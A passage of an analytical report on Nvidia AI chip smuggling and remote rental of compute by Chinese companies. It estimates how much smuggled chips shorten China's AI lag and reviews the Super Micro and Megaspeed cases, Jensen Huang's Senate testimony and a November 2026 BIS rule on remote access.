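| 5 | 1.6 months | 3.3 months | 6.3 months |
| 4.5 | 1.7 months | 3.5 months | 6.8 months |
| 3.3 | 2.2 months | 4.4 months | 8.5 months |
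| 2.5 | 2.8 months | 5.7 months | 11.1 months |

The last two rows apply if China's compute grows more slowly than that of the leading developers.

The main assumption is that developers pool smuggled chips for training as readily as their other chips, but there is evidence against this. The shipments and university purchases that C4ADS found were small and scattered, and the universities' chips came as part of larger contracts. A university can do useful research with a handful of H100s, but DeepSeek cannot add them to its next training run. ChinaTalk also notes that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled chips, although other engineers may be able to repair it. If only half of the smuggled compute were usable for large training runs, and all of the legal and domestic compute were, the gain would fall from 3.3 months to 1.8.

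Most of the estimated volume comes from schemes large enough to fill a data center. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate, probably Epoch AI's, of more than 450,000 smuggled chips and compares them to one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Some developers may have gained more than the national average. If compute grows fivefold a year, a company that doubled its compute with smuggled chips would be 5.2 months ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

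ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could also use about 1 million rented H100-equivalents in foreign data centers, more than from any other source. Adding these to the 1.2 million makes the smuggled chips a smaller part of the total and reduces the gain at fivefold growth to 1.9 months. ChinaTalk doubts that the rented compute is useful for large training runs because of the distance. A reader of the article replied that distance shouldn't be much of an obstacle, and that Chinese restrictions on sending data abroad are a bigger one. The reader is probably right about distance, because the chips in a training run have to be close to each other but not to the engineers.

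The formula also assumes that without smuggling, the buyers would not have obtained compute elsewhere. Some would have rented more compute abroad or bought more H20s while those were legal, so the true gain is probably smaller. But the formula could also understate the gain, because it counts chips at their rated speed. If Huawei's chips perform worse than advertised, China's other compute is worth less than 1.2 million H100-equivalents and the smuggled chips matter more.

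The gain also shrinks unless smugglers keep bringing in more chips. If smuggling had stopped at the end of 2025 and the rest of China's compute grew 2.5-fold in 2026, to 3 million H100-equivalents, the 660,000 smuggled would raise the total by 22%. That is equal to about six weeks of growth at a fivefold annual rate. Epoch AI thinks the breakup of several large operations may have reduced the flow, but its estimate stops at the end of 2025.

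### The detection rate and the two largest cases

Nobody has measured how often chip smuggling is detected, so Epoch AI cites detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that chip smuggling is more like these offences than like drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace earlier transactions without having intercepted the chips in transit. An indictment in 2026 can therefore reveal shipments from 2024.

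The comparison is loose. Tax authorities audit taxpayers, and defrauded investors have a reason to complain, but chip smuggling rarely has such a victim. Nvidia has been paid, the user has the chips and, as Epoch AI notes, selling them is not illegal in China. This suggests that a smaller share of cases is detected. But the model uses the share of compute detected, and a scheme worth billions of dollars is harder to hide than a suitcase of chips, so the detection rate by compute could be well above 25%.

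Dividing by a detection rate is particularly risky when two cases make up most of the total. At the median values, every H100-equivalent that reached China in a known case adds 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = 3.2 to the estimate. The 106,000 expected from Super Micro thus become almost 340,000. The calculation implicitly assumes that for every scheme of that size, about three more remain undiscovered. The hand calculation for the diversion side shows how much depends on this:

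| Assumption | H100-equivalents smuggled | Months gained at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| All cases, 25% detected | 610,000 | 3.1 |
| Without Megaspeed | 430,000 | 2.3 |
| Without Super Micro | 270,000 | 1.5 |
| Without either | 100,000 | 0.6 |
| All cases, 10% detected | 1.5 million | 6.1 |
| All cases, 80% detected | 190,000 | 1.1 |

The resale-side estimate doesn't depend directly on either large case, so it offers some protection if one of them is wrong. However, its figure for sales per vendor is largely a guess. Even so, the total could be below 100,000 H100-equivalents only if both cases were mostly false and the resale market were much smaller than reporters found.

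### Evidence since April 2026

The best new evidence comes from customs records. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, but Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, because smugglers have a strong reason to hide a shipment's destination from Malaysian officials, who might tell the US government, and much less reason to hide its origin from Chinese officials.

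At the average price in the Super Micro case, about $31,000 per chip, the missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100-equivalents if the mix of chips was the same. That one route would account for more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. This makes the lowest estimates harder to defend, but it doesn't settle the total. Trade statistics from two countries often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port or customs officers classifying them differently. Juniewicz also wrote Epoch AI's April estimate, but this evidence doesn't depend on that estimate's assumptions about vendors or detection.

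In October 2026, after banned B300 chips turned up in the network of the state-owned company China Telecom, Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Smuggled chips make up only 3% of the world's compute, and Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips China would need to close much of the gap with the largest American companies. But their share of China's compute is about ten times as large. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute, close to the 52% that ChinaTalk's figures imply. He also estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new licenses, a seventh of the number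 of chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in during 2025.

New cases have also appeared. In October US authorities arrested Greg Lui, whom they accuse of using false paperwork to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore (Popa (2026), in *US charges man with smuggling $300mn of AI servers to China*). At Super Micro's prices, that would be about 17,000 H100-equivalents, which would make it the third-largest case on Epoch AI's list. According to Grunewald, two people who know Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, told The Information that she helped arrange shipments through Chinese companies that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is half the chips in Epoch AI's estimate, though some of them may be the Megaspeed chips already on the list.

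These cases should raise the model's detection rate as well as its count of known chips. The model already assumes that three-quarters of smuggling was undiscovered in April, and the new cases are partly that missing compute, so it would be wrong to add them to the 282,000 and divide by 25% again. With a higher detection rate, Lui's case can leave the total almost unchanged. But if the 240,000 chips were all additional and arrived by the end of 2025, they would add about 340,000 H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's average mix. Known cases would then total about 620,000, close to the median before counting any undiscovered smuggling, and the estimate would have to rise.

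Nvidia now says it has located "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, including those it couldn't find in 2025. If that is right, the diversion estimate falls by about 29%, from 530,000 to roughly 375,000 H100-equivalents.

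## The Super Micro prosecution

The largest case on Epoch AI's list is also the largest US prosecution for smuggling AI chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men linked to Super Micro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The prosecutors allege the men conspired to send servers to China without licenses, using a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion of them. They also allege the men used fake servers to deceive Super Micro's auditors and tried to deceive a US government inspector the same way.

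### The defendants

| Defendant | Role | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw | Co-founder and former board member | Denies the charges, due in court May 3, 2027 |
| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang | Former general manager of the Taiwan office | At large in Taiwan, according to prosecutors |
| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun | Outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer" | Pleaded guilty, sentencing September 8, 2027 |
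| Shuwei "Sam" Shao | Chinese electronics executive | Newly charged |

Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). He is free on a $5 million bond. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling* reported an original trial date of November 2, 2026.

Sun also pleaded not guilty at first. On October 8 he admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* dates his written plea agreement to November 12. The agreement requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, which could make him a witness against Liaw.

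Prosecutors added Shao to the case on December 8, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). According to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026), they allege that he was working on behalf of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company second on Epoch AI's list.

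Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote that the defendants had deceived the company too. In August the company said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Neither statement establishes how many servers went to China.

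### The alleged route

Prosecutors call the Southeast Asian buyer "Company-1". Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told Company-1's executives what to order. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan. From there they went to Company-1, and a logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. This account comes from *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

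Most of this route would look like ordinary business, with an American manufacturer sending goods to its Taiwan branch and selling them to a customer in the region. The diversion allegedly took place on the last leg, after the servers had left Super Micro's possession. To get the orders approved, the defendants and Company-1 allegedly prepared false records naming Company-1 as the final user.

### How many chips the case involves

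The $2.5 billion is the value of Company-1's purchases in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of servers, about a fifth of that total, reached China between late April and mid-May 2025, the only period for which they give a value. The true amount is probably higher, because the $510 million covers only those few weeks and only servers assembled in the United States. But the public statements do not show that all of the other $2 billion went to China.

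The statements don't include a number of chips either. Epoch AI's figure of 80,000 chips for $2.5 billion works out to about $31,000 per chip, or $250,000 for a server with eight. At that price, $510 million would buy about 2,040 servers, containing 16,300 chips in total.

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an FBI official referred to "hundreds of servers", which suggests a smaller number of chips. If the $510 million bought fewer than 1,000 servers, each cost more than $510,000. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy fewer than 40,000 chips, half of Epoch AI's figure. However, the New York version of the statement quotes the same official as saying "significant quantities" instead, so the remark is weak evidence.

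The chips in this case shorten the delay only slightly. If all 80,000 reached Chinese developers, they added about 12% to the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that China had bought legally or made itself by the end of 2025. At fivefold yearly growth, that shortens the delay by about 25 days. If only $510 million of servers got through, the delay is about five days shorter.

### The count of 2,107 servers

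As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases meant to show that Company-1 had enough data-center space for its servers.

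If this is true, the check failed partly because people responsible for sales could influence it. Liaw headed business development and sat on the board, so compliance staff were questioning orders that one of the company's most senior people wanted to ship.

The auditors could have checked the leases against electricity use. At Epoch AI's price, $2.5 billion would buy 10,000 eight-chip servers. Each draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so together they would need about 100 megawatts. A landlord or power company could have told the auditors whether Company-1 had close to that much capacity.

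In August 2025 the compliance team counted 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that the auditors were looking at non-working replicas of Super Micro's machines and that the real servers had already gone to China. EconoTimes reports that, according to the indictment, one auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

The count is close to the 2,040 servers that $510 million would buy. The dummies may therefore have stood in for the servers that allegedly left in April and May, but the match could be a coincidence because the price per server is only an estimate.

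Counting boxes and reading serial numbers can confirm that the right number of labeled objects is in the warehouse, but not that they work. If all 2,107 were dummies, switching on any one would have exposed the fraud. Even if only one in ten had been fake, testing 22 at random would have given a 90% chance of finding at least one fake.

The auditors would have had to choose the 22 servers themselves, because a host who knew which servers were real could have steered them to the real ones. The auditors would also have needed enough power in the warehouse to start a server.

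### The December inspection

Four months later, the Commerce Department arranged its own end-use check of Company-1's purchases. Prosecutors allege that the defendants reused some of the same dummies. On December 18, the day before the inspection, a surveillance camera allegedly recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant at a law firm representing the buyer and answered the inspector's questions.

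The preparations show that the group knew about the visit in advance. An unannounced visit would have been much harder to prepare for. The inspection also came at least seven months after the $510 million of servers had allegedly gone to China, so even a perfect check could not have prevented the loss.

Prosecutors describe the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection but don't say whether it worked. A grand jury indicted the three men only three months later, so investigators may already have suspected Company-1 when they arranged the visit. The August audit is therefore the clearer failure.

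### Taiwan's indictment

On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people with illegally selling servers to Chinese customers. The nine include Super Micro employees and a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan, surnamed Zhang, whom prosecutors called the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). This is the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over alleged illegal exports.

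The case involves 130 servers with Nvidia's B300, a newer chip than any named in the March indictment in New York. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors allege 74 of the servers entered China. If each server held eight chips, that would be 592 chips, less than 1% of Epoch AI's figure for the New York case.

Unlike the US statements on Super Micro, the Taiwanese charges give both the number of servers in the scheme and the number that allegedly arrived. The alleged arrivals make up 57% of the total, near the bottom of the range of half to all that Epoch AI assumes for Super Micro. One small case can't confirm that assumption, but it is a reason not to assume that every server in a smuggling scheme reached a Chinese data center.

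If the allegations against Zhang are true, they also weaken the argument that chip companies can police their own sales. Nvidia and its server makers know their customers better than any government agency does, but that knowledge doesn't prevent smuggling if the employees who have it are taking part.

### The smaller US cases

The other US prosecutions involve amounts ranging from a few million to a few hundred million dollars. Most of the table's figures for these cases come from *Four DOJ Cases Trace Nvidia Chip Smuggling to China* (Dennis, 2026).

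| Case | Value | Chips | Alleged route to China | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, New York | $2.5 billion sold, at least $510 million allegedly diverted | H100, H200 and B200 | Taiwan, then Southeast Asia | One guilty plea, three defendants still facing charges |
| Earthmade Computer, California | $300 million | Nvidia servers | Malaysia and Singapore | Owner Greg Lui charged in October 2026 |
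| Hao Global, Texas | $160 million, including attempted exports | H100 and H200 | Overseas under false labels | Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | $3.89 million in payments from China | 400 A100s exported, 50 H200s stopped | Malaysia and Thailand | Charges filed in November 2025 |

The methods of concealment vary more than the routes. Hao Global labeled its chips as "adapter modules", and Janford posed as a real estate business. Texas prosecutors also allege that a US warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for a nonexistent brand, "SANDKYAN".

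The California shipments needed less disguise. According to EconoTimes, their paperwork listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, and exports there did not require a license at the time. The forms would have given a customs officer in Los Angeles no reason to stop the shipments.

The November 2026 rule formally closes that gap by requiring a license for chips going to either country unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. BIS would now see such an order before it ships. But an applicant can lie to BIS about the final user, just as Company-1 allegedly lied to Super Micro, so the rule will help only if officials check what applicants tell them.

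At least one other US case probably involves Super Micro servers. Prosecutors allege that two Americans and a Hong Kong resident began conspiring in mid-2023 to send servers to China through Thailand. They haven't named the manufacturer, but CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* says it is probably Super Micro.

EconoTimes reviewed five prosecutions with 14 defendants and found guilty pleas and judgments, but also a ruling against the government that excluded key evidence in a case it doesn't name. A jury may therefore never hear some of the evidence behind an indictment.

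### How long detection took

The Super Micro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, and the grand jury indicted the three men 29 months later, on March 17, 2026. Investigators probably knew about it for some of that time, but they have not said when they first suspected it. The charges came about ten months after the $510 million of alleged diversions, which is long enough for five training runs the length of DeepSeek V3's.

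The Florida case was faster, with charges coming ten months after the alleged exports ended. In the Thailand case, more than two and a half years passed between the alleged start of the conspiracy and the charges. In the Taiwan case, the gap can't have been more than 17 months, because Nvidia only announced the B300 in March 2025.

These times are probably shorter than average for smuggling as a whole, because they leave out undiscovered schemes. Charges also don't bring the chips back, and the March statements don't mention recovering any servers from China, so the prosecution can slow Chinese AI only by breaking up the network and deterring other sellers.

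### What the prosecutions prove about scale

Dennis totals the four cases in the table at about $974 million in diverted chips and servers. That total combines different kinds of figures, counting only the $510 million for Super Micro but the full $160 million for Hao Global, although by Epoch AI's count only about a quarter of the chips in that deal reached China. Including all of Company-1's purchases would bring the total to almost $3 billion. Super Micro makes up 52% of the smaller total and 84% of the larger one, so any estimate based on prosecutions depends mostly on how one reads this indictment.

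Even a conviction might not establish how many servers reached China, because a jury can find someone guilty of conspiracy without deciding that. Sun's plea makes it much harder to argue that there was no scheme, but it doesn't prove that Liaw took part or that the whole $2.5 billion was meant for China. A trial could reveal shipping records and messages that narrow the range of estimates, but Liaw's next court date is two years after the alleged shipments of spring 2025.

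Prosecutions also cover only part of the trade. American prosecutors need evidence and defendants they can reach, and selling smuggled chips is legal in China. In March, prosecutors described Company-1's executives and several brokers as taking part but announced charges against only three men. The cases show that large-scale smuggling is possible. Once a court has established the facts, they can also set a minimum for the number of chips smuggled, but they can't show what share of all smuggling they represent.

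The charge against Shao also makes the total less certain. Epoch AI counts Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases, but if Shao was buying Super Micro's servers for Megaspeed, both figures may include some of the same chips. The known total would then be too high.

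## Megaspeed and the renting of chips outside China

Megaspeed, the second-largest case on Epoch AI's list, is a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents them out from data centers in Southeast Asia. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion. US officials suspect that some went on to China, which Megaspeed denies. But its chips could help Chinese developers even if they never left Malaysia, because until November 2026 Chinese companies could rent such chips over the internet, usually legally.

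### Where the money came from

Megaspeed was the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, until 2023. That November a Singaporean shell company bought it, and four days later Nvidia made it an official cloud partner, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation. Megaspeed ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Over the next two years it imported about 800 times that much in Nvidia hardware, more than half of it Blackwells, without explaining how it paid.

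Alibaba seems to be one of Megaspeed's customers. Reuters reviewed 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which record $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). That total may count some machines twice, because the approvals cover both orders from suppliers and deals with customers. Some of the largest contracts involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. One records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips.

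Both work out to about $3.45 million per system. If the systems are the same kind, the deposit covered the full price of the machines, so the tenant was financing the hardware it planned to rent. This matters legally because serving Chinese customers remotely, though "not necessarily illegal" according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, can be unlawful if a company does it on behalf of a Chinese one. A refundable deposit doesn't prove that Megaspeed was buying for Alibaba, but it makes that possibility harder to dismiss.

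### The missing 50,000 chips

Nvidia told US officials how many chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, but Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 too low, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Bloomberg compared that count with the 136,000 chips in the customs records, Nvidia had counted about 86,000. The gap is in what Nvidia knew about sales, so it doesn't by itself show that any chips went missing.

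Bloomberg's other finding is more direct evidence. According to Epoch AI's summary, it suggested that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centers held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported. But chips can sit in storage for innocent reasons, such as a lack of power to run them. Running 136,000 chips in servers like those in the Super Micro case would take roughly 170 megawatts. Bridge Data Centres, a landlord in Malaysia that dropped Megaspeed as a tenant in 2026, reassigned only 68.4 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. Megaspeed also rented space elsewhere, but a company that buys chips faster than it can find power for them will have to store many of them, and stored chips are also the easiest to ship to China.

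In December 2025 Nvidia said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it didn't say how many chips it had found. Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia has more recently claimed to have located "substantially" all of the chips, but it gave no serial numbers that an outsider could check.

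Megaspeed says that it complies with US export controls and that it cooperated with inspections. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The firm works for Megaspeed, so the census will be more convincing if officials test some of the servers themselves.

### The state of the investigations

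The US investigation began in 2024. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June US and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Megaspeed says she left that August.

The Commerce Department later paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, and no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported by November 11, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports, and prosecutors in the Super Micro case have since charged a man who they say was working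 for Megaspeed. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has said his country's investigation will continue too (AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026)).

On November 23, 2026, BIS put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Selling them any product covered by US export rules now requires a license, which BIS will deny by default. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. It did not say in the rule that any diversion took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex and says it has never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

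The blacklisting came nearly a year and a half after the inspection. Malaysian trade records show that in November 2025 Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, among Nvidia's newest chips, worth about $787 million.

### What Jensen Huang told the Senate

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he now believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was the first time he had acknowledged this in public.

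In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion. He argued that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, so nobody would be carrying one in a backpack, and that Nvidia's customers "monitor themselves very carefully". Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren quoted these remarks in a March 2026 letter and pointed out that Singapore was already investigating chip diversion when Huang made them (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The argument about weight was also weak, since smugglers can ship two tons of equipment by air or sea, or take it apart.

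At the hearing Huang said he had learned in 2024 of the US investigation into Megaspeed, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He therefore knew about it when he said there was no evidence. An investigation isn't proof, and he told Warren that his earlier statement "was not a lie" because he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. But Nvidia and Huang have given accounts of the company that are hard to reconcile:

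| When | What Nvidia or Huang said |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Inventory checks had found everything in place, and the US government had told Nvidia it did not need to cut off Megaspeed |
| About August 2026 | Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about Alice Huang |
| November 2026 | Nvidia had banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025 |
| December 2026 | Nvidia stopped selling because Megaspeed seemed not to want it to inspect "some of the boxes" |

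Nvidia's general counsel made the second statement in a call to a White House official, according to a person familiar with the call who spoke to Bloomberg. The last matters most for judging how many chips were smuggled. A customer that won't let its supplier open boxes may be hiding something. If Nvidia had that impression by June 2025, its assurance five months later that everything was in place left out a serious doubt.

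Huang also said he had never given confidential information to Alice Huang, with whom he had a relationship. His testimony doesn't help much with estimates of smuggling, because the published accounts don't include the number of chips smuggled. It does mean that the US government, prosecutors and Nvidia now agree that the trade exists.

### How Nvidia checks its customers

Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through distributors, server makers and cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Each company in the chain knows its own customer but may not know that customer's customers. One of Megaspeed's suppliers was Aivres, a California server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company that the US blacklisted in 2023. Megaspeed rented capacity to Apex, which belongs to Alibaba. Nvidia would have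 had to trace its chips through three other companies to know who was using them.

This arrangement might also explain the GB300s. Nvidia says that since the ban it has sent Megaspeed only parts and replacement components, with Commerce's permission, but $787 million seems too much for parts alone. A server maker could have delivered the chips from stock or an earlier order, in which case Nvidia's "no-sell" list didn't cover enough of the supply chain. Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia partner in November 2026.

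Ignorance is only a limited defense under US law. Banks and Warren noted that export rules define "knowledge" to include being aware that something is highly probable, and that officials can infer this awareness if a company deliberately avoids the facts. They asked the Commerce Department to inspect end users itself instead of relying on assurances from executives with a financial interest in the outcome.

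Nvidia announced expanded export control and national security programs on November 30 (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Huang told the Senate that the company had created new compliance and national security oversight posts and was using its Fleet Intelligence technology to help locate its chips. Nvidia says it does not plan to sell to Aivres.

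Locating chips electronically is better than counting boxes, because a dummy server can't respond to a location check. But it works only while a chip is running and connected, so it would miss chips sitting in a warehouse, and a buyer in China would have good reason to block the signal. If customers had to keep location reporting on, Nvidia would at least know where to send an inspector when a chip stopped reporting. The technology also can't identify who is renting a chip that is where it should be.

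### Why Chinese companies could rent the same chips

Export controls apply when someone ships a chip to another country or hands it over to another company. Renting a chip in a Malaysian data center involves neither, because the chip stays there and still belongs to the company renting it out. The customer only sends data and instructions and receives the results.

Since October 2023, Chinese-owned companies have needed a license to buy restricted chips anywhere in the world. Megaspeed presented itself as Singaporean, and Nvidia said Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. Nvidia's chips could therefore be sold to Megaspeed in Singapore or Malaysia without a license, and nothing in the rules clearly stopped Megaspeed from renting them to Alibaba. Nvidia defended this kind of business as a way to maintain American leadership in AI. The rental company buys American hardware, and the chips remain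 in countries where the US government has some influence.

Critics called renting chips outside China a loophole. Tim Scott, the Senate committee's chairman, listed remote access alongside smuggling in his opening statement (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A Chinese developer can train the same model on a chip in Johor as on one in Shanghai, so controlling only the chip's location makes little sense if the aim is to limit Chinese AI.

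### How much compute Chinese companies rent

The only overall estimate, from ChinaTalk, is that Chinese companies have access to about 1 million H100-equivalents in foreign data centers. The Megaspeed records allow a partial check. AsiaOne reports that Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia. One of Nvidia's racks of 72 Blackwell chips costs about $3.45 million, or $48,000 per chip, which is close to the $45,000 in the customs records for the GB300s. At $48,000 per chip, $4.2 billion would buy about 88,000 chips, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents if each chip counts as 2.5 H100s.

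So one Alibaba subsidiary might account for a fifth of ChinaTalk's figure of 1 million, which makes that figure look plausible. The subsidiary's share would have nearly three times the computing power of the 75,000 H200s that BIS licensed Alibaba to buy. But some of the money may have paid for buildings and electricity, and some of the machines may never have gone into service. The records don't show who used the computing power, or whether Chinese companies accessed it remotely.

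ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have 2.8 million H100-equivalents, of which about 450,000 are smuggled. The table shows how much longer the delay would be without each source of chips, calculated from ChinaTalk's numbers with the delay formula.

| Compute removed | Compute left | Extra delay if compute grows fivefold a year | Extra delay if it grows 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 2.35 million | 1.3 months | 2.3 months |
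| Rented chips abroad | 1.8 million | 3.3 months | 5.8 months |
| Both | 1.35 million | 5.4 months | 9.6 months |

On these figures, renting shortens the delay about two and a half times as much as smuggling does. Ending both would lengthen the delay by more than the sum of their separate effects, because each loss of compute matters more when less is left. If Chinese companies rent only half as much as ChinaTalk estimates, renting still shortens the delay by 1.8 months at fivefold growth, slightly more than smuggling does.

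A rented chip may also be more useful than a smuggled one. Its owner can get repairs and spare parts from Nvidia, and can connect thousands of chips in one building without hiding them. Large companies that avoid smuggled chips for legal reasons could rent openly. Beijing's restrictions on chip imports don't stop them from renting chips abroad, although its rules on sending data abroad may.

The main weakness of renting, for a Chinese company, is that Washington can end it, because a company that rents out chips in Malaysia depends on American suppliers for its next order. Smuggled chips in Inner Mongolia will keep working whatever BIS does.

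### The rule of November 16, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to end, or at least control, this renting with a rule that it released on November 16, 2026 and that took effect three days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to ship restricted chips to any data center abroad if the exporter knows that the data center will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries, so Apex's registration in Singapore would not exempt it.

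"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 per chip, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

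DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same processing power, so a landlord would now need a license to host a cluster of that size. But the limit still leaves room to train a model like V3, which took 2.788 million GPU-hours, because 760 chips could supply that many in about five months. BIS adds up the capacity of data centers that are linked to share work, which should stop a landlord from splitting one large cluster among several buildings. A developer could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected landlords, but couldn't easily use them together for one training run.

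The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data center starts supplying significant compute to Chinese companies after buying its chips, its owner or operator needs a license. Those already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain one if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case, with no presumption that it will refuse them. The rule could therefore cut off most of the rented compute or very little of it, depending on what BIS approves. Tencent and Alibaba have already warned of delays, which suggests they expect to lose some of the compute they rent.

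Commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user, are exempt. BIS argues that they don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption helps Chinese retailers and social media companies, which run such systems on a huge scale. These companies could also say that chips are for recommender systems and then use them for something else.

A separate part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS thinks the risk of diversion is higher than normal. Companies are exempt if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States and the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia, while a new company like Megaspeed would have to apply before its first delivery. The exemption covers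 only the country requirement, so an American-owned data center in Malaysia would still need a license to supply significant compute to ByteDance.

According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, BIS issued the rule without first asking for comments but will accept them until January 19, 2027. BIS may change the threshold in response. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legality of past rentals to Chinese companies "contestable". If BIS is right, some rentals that companies thought were legal were not, and the companies that rented out the chips could face penalties.

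### What remains hard to verify

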